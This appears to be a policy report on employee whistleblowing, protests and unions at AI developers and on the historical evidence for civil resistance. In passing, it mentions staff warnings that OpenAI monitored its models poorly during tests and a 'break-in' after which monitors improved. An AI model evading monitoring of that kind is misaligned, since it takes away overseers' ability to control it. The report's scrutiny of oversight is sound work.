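Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On September 29, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies made four voluntary commitments, including one to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that the dismissals came two days later. The article is by people who support AI whistleblowers and favour stronger oversight, but the dates are not in dispute. On December 3, the White House announced that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

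Auditors will learn much less if employees are afraid to speak to them, because engineers can explain things that test results don't show, such as which tests the team dropped or why nobody read the logs. Yet an employee who tells an auditor these things may have no legal protection. The outside evaluator METR is a private non-profit organisation, so American whistleblower laws usually don't cover a warning to it, even when the company has invited the evaluation. An employee could argue that an evaluator hired by the company is one of its internal channels, but a court might not accept this.

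The accord doesn't help, because President Trump called it only "morally binding". Financial auditors are in a stronger position because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids officers and directors of listed companies to coerce or mislead them. A voluntary promise to hire an AI auditor doesn't make it an offence to coerce or mislead that auditor, and the company can still decide afterwards that an employee told the auditor too much.

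Confidentiality agreements also make disclosure difficult. A company can permit staff to discuss its secrets with an evaluator, but an employee who has only a manager's spoken permission will struggle to prove what it covered. During the Hugging Face investigation, the three researchers write, "internal policies were being developed in real time". Someone in Korbak's job might have to decide within minutes whether to answer METR's question, and saying less would be safer for the employee.

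AI safety is also a small field where work and friendship overlap. Balesni helped found Apollo Research, now one of OpenAI's assessors, before he joined OpenAI. When someone in that position messages an old colleague, even the two of them may find it hard to tell whether the conversation is official. OpenAI also has a legitimate worry, since an evaluator who works with several developers could carry one developer's secrets to another.

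The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A useful rule would name the people who may talk to the evaluator, the subjects they may discuss and the channel they should use, and would protect anyone who follows it from punishment. The channel should keep records. A full record of the chats could show whether Korbak had followed the rules. It would be better for the evaluator, rather than the company, to hold the records, because some employees will want to tell the evaluator about their own managers.

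### Earlier cases at OpenAI

In 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a colleague for alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* noted that nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked, and speculated about Q*, a secret project on reasoning.

That June, Aschenbrenner gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a more mundane account. He said he had shared a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. He also said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz stresses that these details are only "according to Leopold".

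He had also sent board members a memo saying OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said the company reprimanded him for the memo and later cited it when firing him. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. In July 2024, The New York Times revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that the memo had followed this breach. The breach makes his warning more credible but does not settle why OpenAI fired him.

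In both disputes, the employee consulted outside experts, believed the material was harmless, and learned that the company disagreed only when it fired them. OpenAI fired people for this in 2024 and again in 2026, so either its own safety staff find its rules hard to understand or some employees keep ignoring them. OpenAI could show which is true by publishing the rules.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the executive in charge of product policy, according to The Wall Street Journal. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, and had told colleagues that the company could not reliably keep such content away from teenagers. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". The company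 postponed the feature in March. Her objections may have contributed to the delay, but other people also objected.

Beiermeister's disagreement was mainly internal and concerned a lawful product, so even a good whistleblower law might not cover it. Her case also shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a dismissal. Her employer gave a reason unrelated to safety, and the evidence for it is in a personnel file that the company has good reasons not to publish.

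David Robinson resigned publicly from OpenAI in October 2026, so there was no dismissal to dispute. An employee who resigns denies the employer the chance to give its own reason for the departure, but also gives up any ordinary claim for unfair dismissal.

### Microsoft and Facebook

In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, would produce violent and sexualised pictures in response to innocent requests. He reported this inside the company, which referred him to OpenAI because the product used an OpenAI model. When he got no reply, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. He did, but then wrote to members of Congress. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and showed the pictures to CNBC.

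Microsoft said that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and that Jones should use its internal channels. He had already spent about three months on those channels and on letters to politicians. Two days after its first report, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts he had complained about. Journalists could enter the same prompts into the product and see the pictures themselves, which no one outside a company can do with an unreleased model.

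Frances Haugen's 2021 disclosures about Facebook are the best-known example of what a well-prepared whistleblower can do. Haugen was a product manager on a team that fought election misinformation, and said she lost faith in the company when it dissolved the team after the 2020 election. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes this as a common sequence at technology companies, in which executives back a safety team, then lose interest and cut its funding, and after employees speak out, the company abolishes the team and declares its work everyone's responsibility.

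Before leaving Facebook, Haugen copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Lawyers from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit, helped her file complaints with the SEC alleging that Facebook had misled investors about what its research showed. Haugen also gave documents to The Wall Street Journal and Congress, and testified in the Senate in October 2021. Facebook replied that she had misrepresented the research and had worked there for less than two years without attending decisive meetings with top executives. This reply did little to discredit her, because people could read the research themselves.

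Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children within two weeks of the first articles. A group of state attorneys general opened an investigation that November, and dozens of states sued the company in 2023. The complaints to the SEC had less visible results, but they gave Haugen a legal basis for handing over the documents. She had left the company before the articles appeared, so Facebook could not fire her, and she told The New York Times that an early investment in cryptocurrency had made her financially secure. Few AI researchers could do all of this, since their employer may have made no false statement to investors, and the most important facts may be about a model that no outsider can test.

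### When a disclosure changed something

| Case | What the employee disclosed | Channel | Company's response | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen, Facebook, 2021 | Internal research on harm to users | SEC, Congress, press, with lawyers | Said she misrepresented the research | Instagram for children paused; state investigation and lawsuits |
| Jones, Microsoft, 2023–24 | Harmful pictures from a released product | Managers, then Congress, a regulator, the board and press | Told him to remove a public letter | Some requests blocked within days of press coverage |
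| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2023–24 | Weak security | Board | Reprimand, then dismissal over an alleged leak | No known change from his memo |
| Two employees, OpenAI, 2026 | Poor monitoring of models in tests | Executives | Said the tests had to move fast | Better monitors, but only after the break-in |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | Risks of a planned product | Colleagues | Dismissal for alleged discrimination, which she denies | Product postponed, for unclear reasons |
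| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Disputed | Outside evaluators, board members and executives; later an open letter | Dismissal for alleged mishandling of information | Questions from Congress |

Companies changed course fastest when outsiders could check the complaint for themselves, as with Jones's pictures and Haugen's documents. OpenAI likewise dropped its exit agreements after journalists obtained copies. Authorities opened investigations when they received evidence of something they already had the power to pursue, such as harm to consumers. The warnings about security and monitoring at OpenAI, by contrast, concerned systems that only insiders could examine, and went to the people whose decisions they criticised.

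Press coverage alone helped the three researchers less. Newspapers around the world reported their dismissal within days, but focused mostly on who had broken which rule. Readers learned little about whether OpenAI's newest models were too hard to monitor, the danger the researchers most wanted to discuss. An employer that disputes an employee's conduct can, intentionally or not, draw attention away from the employee's warning.

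These patterns are only suggestive, because the known cases are few and badly skewed toward failures. People outside a company seldom hear about an internal warning that worked. Suppose a developer's employees gave 100 warnings in a year, and managers dealt with 80, wrongly ignored 15 that led to no harm, and ignored five that ended in accidents or dismissals. If newspapers covered only those five, internal reporting would appear to fail every time, although it had worked in 80% of cases.

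Other missing cases would make the companies look worse. Some employees noticed a danger and told nobody, and others may have accepted a settlement that forbids them to discuss it. An outsider cannot tell which kind is more common. SB 53 should provide a little more information, because from January 2027 it requires California's attorney general to produce an anonymized yearly summary of reports from covered employees.

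## Cases of petitions, walkouts and union drives at AI developers

Group protests are easier to study than internal warnings because organisers usually want publicity and count the people who join. The percentages in the table are rough, and those for Google are based on the headcount of its parent company, Alphabet.

| Case | Demand | Who joined | Cost threatened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
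| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | End a Pentagon contract | About 4,000 signed (5%); about a dozen resigned | Bad publicity, loss of engineers | Google let the contract lapse; its weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
| Google walkout, 2018 | Better handling of sexual harassment | About 20,000 (21%) | A few hours' work, bad publicity | Google dropped compulsory arbitration |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Bring back the chief executive, replace the board | About 738 of 770 (96%) | Loss of almost the whole staff | The board gave in within two days of the letter |
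| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | End a cloud contract with Israel | Dozens (under 0.1%) | Two offices disrupted for a day | About 50 dismissals; the contract continued |
| Microsoft, 2025 | End services to the Israeli military | Perhaps 1% signed; a handful occupied an office | Disrupted events, bad publicity | Dismissals, then withdrawal of some services from one unit |
| Google and OpenAI letter, February 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's terms for military AI | Hundreds (under 1% at Google) | None stated | Both companies signed deals |
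| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Government support for slowing automated AI research | Over 1,100 at several companies | None stated | Support from chief executives, no binding rule |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Union recognition and an end to military uses | Unpublished, in a group of about 1,000 | Possible "research strikes" | Application pending |

### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In 2017, the Pentagon started Project Maven to use machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google took a contract to help. Some employees objected internally, without success. Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. A month later, The New York Times published a letter in which more than 3,100 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". By mid-May the letter had about 4,000 signatures, and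 Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

Google could easily afford to lose the contract. It put the contract's value at $9 million, though leaked emails mentioned $15 million at first and suggested this might later grow to $250 million a year. Even the largest figure was less than 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue of about $137 billion. Google was also competing for scarce AI researchers, and public resignations may have worried managers more than the lost revenue.

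It is hard to say how much of this was due to the staff and how much to the press. The internal objections achieved little before Gizmodo's article. But journalists relied on employees for the leaked emails, and the petition kept the story in the news for months. Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company, which could refer to the reaction of staff or of the press.

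A week after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In October 2018, it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit these principles. Google also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

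Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, arguing that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI for national security. The Pentagon had meanwhile continued Maven with other contractors. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the US has reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the war in Iran. Employees changed Google's conduct for several years but did not stop the project they objected to.

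A second protest at Google in 2018 drew about 20,000 employees, five times as many as the first. They walked out on November 1 after The New York Times reported that the company had paid $90 million to an executive who was accused of sexual misconduct and denied it. Within a week, Google stopped forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration, and it later did the same for other disputes. It rejected a demand for an employee representative on the board. The arbitration change has been more durable than the weapons pledge, partly because Congress passed a law in 2022 that lets anyone with a harassment claim avoid compulsory arbitration. The change also took away very little of Google's revenue or control over its products, so the company had less reason to reverse it.

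### Sit-ins at Google and Microsoft

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel. On April 16, 2024, Google employees held sit-ins to protest the contract at the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day, and the organisers put the total at about 50 within a week. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed took part in the disruption, while the organisers said some were bystanders.

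The small turnout cannot be the whole reason this protest failed. A month later, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the AI laboratory, signed a letter asking it to drop its military contracts, according to TIME. About the same share of Google's employees had signed the Maven petition, but four employees told the magazine that they had received no meaningful response to the DeepMind letter.

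Google had more to lose by ending Nimbus than by ending Maven. It could let the Maven contract expire, but Nimbus still had years to run, and Israeli officials said in 2021 that its terms prevented the companies from cutting off service because of a boycott. Employees had also become easier to replace. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that current and former staff blame layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI for their loss of leverage since 2018.

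Microsoft at first responded much as Google had. In April 2025, it fired two engineers who had interrupted its fiftieth anniversary celebrations to protest its work for the Israeli military. In May, it said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

On August 6, The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft ordered a new review nine days later. On August 26, protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired four employees over protests that month. On September 25, Microsoft stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to the unit but continued the rest of its business with the Israeli military.

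The press report seems to have mattered more than the sit-in. Employees had campaigned for more than a year without getting Microsoft to withdraw any service, and the company ordered its new review before anyone occupied Smith's office. Smith also thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments to customers. The protests may still have made it harder for Microsoft to drop the matter.

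Staff can put pressure on a company by leaking information as well as by holding sit-ins. The Guardian based its report on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews, and some of its sources worked for the company. A few employees who passed on evidence may have achieved more than the colleagues who lost their jobs for protesting. As with Maven, the customer could switch to another provider, and The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

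### OpenAI in November 2023

The largest and most successful staff revolt at an AI developer took place at OpenAI and was not about military work. A non-profit board controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. Altman had said it was important that the board could fire him.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

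Executives and investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. The board refused and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

On Monday, more than 500 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. About 738 of 770 employees had soon signed. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who was one of the four directors who had fired Altman. Late on Tuesday, the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned, and of the four directors, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

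OpenAI could not have quickly replaced 96% of its staff, and would have struggled to keep ChatGPT running without them. The employees risked very little. Their letter said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, and the senior executives who would normally punish a protest had also signed. Refusing to sign may even have felt riskier than signing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that some employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

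The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell equity at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee with $2 million of equity to sell could have ended up with nothing if the company collapsed. Microsoft's promise to match employees' pay made that prospect less frightening but did not remove it.

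Money is probably not the only explanation. Many employees liked Altman or feared losing years of work, and the board had asked them to accept a drastic decision without giving its reasons. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed could be "consistent with the mission". Whatever the directors meant, this was bound to alarm people who had joined OpenAI because they believed in it.

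This case counts against the view that employees will restrain AI developers. The employees had more power than in any other case in the table, and they used it to defeat the board, which was supposed to restrain the chief executive. Employees who stand to gain from a company's growth may well prefer an ambitious chief executive to cautious directors.

A more favourable interpretation is that they corrected a mistake. In March 2024, OpenAI said that an outside law firm had found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, but that his conduct did not require his removal. The firm also concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner, however, says that Altman withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it.

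The employees had little evidence for choosing between these accounts. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had given the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Almost none of the employees who signed the letter can have read the memo. If the board had explained itself on the first day, it might have kept some staff on its side, though probably not most.

Employees who wanted to stop a dangerous release would be in a much weaker position than OpenAI's employees were. They would have to oppose their managers instead of supporting them, and success might reduce the value of their shares. A competitor might hire them, but would be unlikely to offer jobs to the entire staff to help them delay a product. OpenAI's employees showed that a developer can't resist nearly all of its staff, but 96% of employees seem unlikely to unite over a safety test.

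### The letters of 2026

Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that, in response, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and defence contractors to stop using its products.

In February, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse the same uses. More than 300 people at Google and 60 at OpenAI had signed by February 27, according to TechCrunch, and others signed later. The letter argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. A company that refuses alone loses the contract to a competitor, but all of them may keep their limits if they refuse together.

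The idea was sound, but the signatories threatened no action if their leaders ignored them. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The company tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later, after public criticism. Google signed a deal in April, and more than 600 of its employees opposed it in another open letter. That was about 0.3% of Alphabet's staff, compared with 5% for Maven.

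Google defends the agreement by saying that it belongs to a broad group of companies supporting national security. Its spokeswoman said that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The critics complain that the deal contains few limits they could enforce. By May 1, the Pentagon had named eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). With so many suppliers, one company's refusal would probably inconvenience the military only briefly.

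*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signers included 394 OpenAI employees, about half the number who had threatened to leave in 2023, when the company was several times smaller.

The demand was addressed to the government, so employers could support it without giving anything up. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call, Axios reported. The letter may have made it easier for them to take this position, but the break-in at Hugging Face had also alarmed people that summer. No developer has accepted a binding limit on its pace as a result, and President Trump said in November that he opposed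 "any form of robust regulation".

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Unions are rare in the technology industry. In the United States, only 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to one, according to official figures that Steinhorn cites. Google DeepMind's staff in London want to form the first recognised union at a frontier AI developer.

The union campaign at Google began in February 2025, when the company removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons, and gained momentum after the Pentagon deal. In May 2026, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them. The employees want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. One employee told Computer Weekly that managers had repeatedly described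 the work for Israel as administrative. The employee said that even administrative tools would make the killing in Gaza cheaper and faster.

CWU members at DeepMind voted on the request for recognition, and 98% backed it. The union has not published how many took part. Some headlines said, misleadingly, that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise, but Nolan quotes a DeepMind spokesperson who pointed out that there had been no vote among employees in general. If 100 members voted, for example, the 98 in favour would be about a tenth of the people the unions want to bargain for.

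Google rejected the request but offered talks through Acas, a public conciliation service. The talks were to last 20 working days unless both sides agreed to extend them, according to Muvija M's *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The CWU initially welcomed the offer and predicted a formal ballot within months in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

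Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarises a WIRED report that the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee on November 12. A CWU official told WIRED that managers had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees who wanted a union and those who did not.

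No source reports that the committee has ordered a ballot. WIRED gave no date for a vote, and Steinhorn wrote on December 1 only that the staff would vote soon.

Reports also differ on how many people could vote. WIRED, which saw the application, reports about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 as the size of the London office. The unions are probably applying to represent most of the office but not all of it, so about 1,000 is the better figure for the ballot. The committee may still change the group. In the year to March 2026, it had to decide the boundaries of 13 such groups and accepted the union's proposal for nine, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

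Getting the application accepted should be fairly easy. Since April 2026, a union has had to show only that 10% of the group are members, which would be 100 people at DeepMind. It no longer has to show that a majority would probably favour recognition. If a majority of the group are already members, the union can ask for recognition without a ballot, and 16 unions obtained it that way during the year. The DeepMind organisers are preparing for a ballot, so their membership may still be below half.

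The new voting rules also help them. The organisers hope for a turnout above 50%. If 500 of 1,000 people voted, 251 votes would now win, whereas the old rule would have required 400, or 80% of the votes cast.

The two unions had already tried to organise Google's British staff more widely. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* describes a campaign, after the 2023 layoffs, over pay, reorganisations and disciplinary procedures. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an application by the same unions over Google UK, published that November. The application evidently did not lead to recognition, since Google still had no recognised union in Britain the following May.

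British law can force an employer to bargain over pay, which was one of the older campaign's concerns, but not over most of the issues in the DeepMind campaign. Google would therefore not have to discuss its military contracts even if the employees clearly won the ballot, and they would have to rely on publicity, resignations or strikes.

DeepMind staff in several countries have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work expected to significantly improve core products such as the AI assistant Gemini. A strike would harm Google only when its next model fell behind. DeepMind also has about a dozen offices in Europe and North America, and could move some of the work to them. A strike confined to London would probably have to last months to do Google much harm.

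Resignations may worry managers more. Employees told Steinhorn that keeping researchers is a major concern for the company, and that it has not laid anyone off in years. But people who resign over military work are also likely to support the union. Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October, had been part of the union campaign, and her departure brought it publicity but lost it a vote. In a farewell letter that Biddle quotes, she urged colleagues to "stay human". The BBC found that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes.

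The organisers have tried to avoid having leaders whom the company could single out. They took the idea partly from Serbia's student protest movement, which had no public figurehead. This makes retaliation more difficult, but it may make it harder to win over cautious colleagues, who might want to know who would negotiate for them.

Another union, Prospect, could complicate matters. It gained access to Google's British offices in November and wants recognition for a wider group of staff, with a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI, as Stan reports. Under the recognition rules, a voluntary agreement with one independent union can block another union's application if the agreement covers even one worker in the same group. Prospect has only an access agreement so far, and nothing suggests that Google plans to recognise it to block the others. But a company facing demands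 about pay from one union and about weapons from another would have an obvious reason to prefer the first.

### Who should decide

Opponents of these campaigns argue that elected governments should decide defence policy, and that a few hundred well-paid engineers have no mandate to overrule them. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2018 that the United States would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. A similar argument applies to products, since directors are legally responsible for a company's decisions and employees who dislike those decisions can leave. Employees may also use their power in ways that safety advocates would oppose, such as forcing a cautious board to approve a release.

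The usual reply is that employees who refuse to do a job are not making policy. When Google dropped Maven, the elected government kept its policy and hired someone else. The executives who sign or reject military contracts are not elected either. If Anthropic's managers could legitimately reject the Pentagon's terms, it is hard to see why engineers may never refuse a task.

This reply is convincing when employees ask for a personal right to refuse, because colleagues who support the work can still do it. It is less convincing when they demand that the company cancel a contract, since they are then deciding for those colleagues too. It is weakest when the staff of every capable developer refuse together, as *We Will Not Be Divided* encouraged their leaders to do, because the government then has no alternative supplier. A refusal would also be most effective in that case.

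Refusals over safety are easier to defend if they are temporary. Employees who delay a release by a month so that outsiders can test the model give regulators and legislators time to act, and the company can still release it afterwards. People outside the company would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model but have no say in the company's decisions. An indefinite refusal needs a better justification, because it replaces the decision of a board or government with the employees' own.

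A ballot like the one DeepMind's organisers want would partly answer the complaint that activists are a noisy minority, because employees who oppose the union could vote against it, whereas petitions don't count the people who disagree. But even a unanimous vote would show only what a thousand people in London want, and most of the people affected by Google's military contracts would have no vote.

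## Historical evidence on refusal to cooperate with abuses of power

Staff campaigns at AI developers are too few and too recent to show how often employees can stop something their leaders are determined to do. People have been refusing to cooperate with governments for much longer, and political scientists have counted how often those refusals succeeded.

### Campaigns against governments

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. They classed a campaign as nonviolent if it relied mainly on methods such as strikes, boycotts and protests, and as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the outcome.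 One that won only major concessions counted as a limited success, and one still under way in 2006 counted as a failure.

By this measure, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth attribute the difference partly to higher participation, since more people will join a strike than an armed rebellion. They also argue that governments that attack unarmed people often lose support at home and abroad.

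Large-scale defections, in which soldiers and police stopped obeying orders, multiplied a nonviolent campaign's odds of success by about 46, enough to raise a 20% chance of success to about 92%. This estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, and it may exaggerate the effect of defections because soldiers also abandon governments that are already losing. Defections were not essential to success, as they occurred in only about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns.

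Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 2019 and found a similar overall success rate of 51%, but the rate had peaked at 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded.

Chenoweth attributes the decline mainly to changes in the campaigns. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of a country's population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Organisers can now use social media to gather large crowds within days, often before they have built an organisation that can plan, negotiate or keep going. They also rely more on demonstrations and less on general strikes, which disrupt the economy and can win concessions sooner.

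Governments have adapted too. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth now particularly emphasises a fall in defections. Authoritarian governments train their forces not to sympathise with crowds, dismiss officers whose loyalty they doubt, and sometimes bring in foreign troops or mercenaries who have no friends among the protesters.

### How reliable the figures are

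Historians are more likely to record a movement that topples a government than one that the police break up in its first week. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge this bias and asked experts to suggest failed campaigns they had missed. Their figures still cover only campaigns that grew large, with at least 1,000 participants according to Harvard Magazine. A movement's chance of success at the time of its first meeting must be much lower than 53%.

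The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq argued in 2015 that the data omitted 13 South American campaigns, including 11 nonviolent ones, only three of which had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria. Adding all 11 to roughly 100 nonviolent campaigns with a 53% success rate would lower the rate only to about 50%. The rate would fall to 26% only if the data had omitted about 100 failures and no successes.

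The statistical evidence that nonviolence itself caused the higher success rate is weaker. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) reproduced eight analyses from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. In three of them, nonviolence had no statistically significant effect of its own. The book had marked those results as significant because nonviolence and the number of participants were significant together. Combining the two makes some sense, since nonviolence is supposed to work by attracting participants. But the most detailed analyses covered only 134 campaigns, and Dworschak calculates that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign would, on average, overturn the main finding.

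Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, saying that the original work misreported some results and that the data provide no clear basis for a large nonviolent advantage. They do not claim that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan disagree. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists their August 2026 working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*.

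Most of this dispute matters little to employees because they are not considering violence. They need to know which peaceful campaigns succeed.

### Whether unions help

Butcher, Gray and Mitchell (2018), in *Striking it Free?*, tested whether campaigns against governments do better when national trade unions take part. They expected unions to give a campaign leverage, because the state partly depends on union members' work. They also expected unions to help a campaign survive the arrest of a few leaders, because unions have local branches as well as a national structure.

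The results fit both expectations. Campaigns with national unions were more likely to succeed in the short term and less likely to fail. Large campaigns were also more likely to succeed, but size was not reliably linked to outright failure, presumably because big crowds can disperse as quickly as they gather. However, unions may join campaigns that already look promising, which would make them seem more useful than they are.

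Unions do not always resist, either. Ahlquist and Ntounias's *Labor Unions Are Not the Bulwark of Democracy* (2026) examines 11 cases since 2000 in which elected governments weakened democracy. Existing unions were not key players in the resistance in any of these cases, and some major unions gave in to the government or worked with it. The paper also considers whether unions make anti-democratic politicians less likely to win power in the first place. It finds no link in wealthy democracies between union membership and the vote for anti-democratic parties.

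These findings are compatible, because Butcher and colleagues studied campaigns that had already begun, while Ahlquist and Ntounias studied situations that might have led to a campaign. A coup gives unions an obvious day to strike, whereas the gradual weakening of courts and newspapers over several years does not. When soldiers tried to seize power in Burkina Faso in 2015, the unions immediately called a general strike and used their networks to organise resistance across the country, according to Peace Science Digest. The coup collapsed within about a week, though units of the regular army had also marched on the capital to stop it.

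### Five cases

The five cases below show what the participants withheld and how soon somebody else could have supplied it, which the data on campaigns do not. They include a clear failure. Two concern work at private companies or for their customers abroad, and one concerns a secret weapons project.

| Case | What people withheld | Who took part | Could others do the work? | Reprisals | Result |
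|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapp Putsch, Germany, 1920 | Transport, power, official paperwork | About 12 million | Not on that scale | Shootings; over 1,000 deaths in the Ruhr afterwards | Coup collapsed within five days |
| Iranian oil strikes, 1978–79 | Oil production | About 37,000 | Only a fraction of it | Arrests, threats of dismissal, troops at the oilfields | Exports stopped; the Shah left |
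| Rolls-Royce, East Kilbride, 1974–78 | Servicing of Chilean jet engines | A few inspectors, backed by a large factory | Not easily | No known dismissals | Engines stuck for four years |
| Polaroid, 1970–77 | No work, but a call for a customer boycott | A small group | Within days | One organiser dismissed | Sales limited, then withdrawal |
| Manhattan Project petition, 1945 | Nothing | 70 scientists in Chicago | Most of it was already done | Investigation of the organiser | The bombs were used |

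The Kapp Putsch began on March 13, 1920, when several thousand rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor. Army commanders would not fire on the rebels, so the elected government fled. Its Social Democratic members and the trade unions called a general strike, which stopped trains, trams and power stations. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up on March 17.

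The strike was not the only reason Kapp failed. He had prepared badly, and most generals waited to see who would win instead of joining him. But the lack of electricity and trains in the capital must have helped them decide. Kapp also had no one to replace the strikers, because they were the same people he was trying to govern.

The strikers were much less successful when they demanded more than the return of the old government. The unions continued the strike for several days to demand a say in the next government and a purge of disloyal officials, but most of the promises they received were not kept. When armed workers in the Ruhr fought on, the restored government sent troops against them, including units that had supported the coup.

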